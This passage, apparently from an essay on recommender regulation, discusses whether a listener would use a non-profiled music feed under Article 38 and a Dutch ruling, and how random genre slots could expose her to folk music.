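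People with unusual listening habits would learn the most about their tastes from a feed of popular music, since the hits are new to them. Suppose one track in twenty on such a feed is folk. A listener who needs three folk tracks to change her mind about the genre would hear them within about sixty tracks, if she didn't skip them.

She also has to switch the feed on, and Fabbri asks whether people will use this control once they have it. A listener who is confident that she dislikes folk has little reason to look for a feed that might play it. If she tries one, the Dutch ruling makes it easier to stay with it, but she may still find it worse at first and switch back.

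The feed that would teach her the most may also fail to meet Article 38's requirement. To find the gaps in her experience, a service needs a record of what she has heard, and using that record to predict what would be new or informative for her would probably be profiling. The service could still offer such a feed alongside one that meets the requirement. In a feed that doesn't use her history, it could reserve a few places for single tracks from randomly chosen genres, which would eventually include folk regardless of what she had played or skipped.
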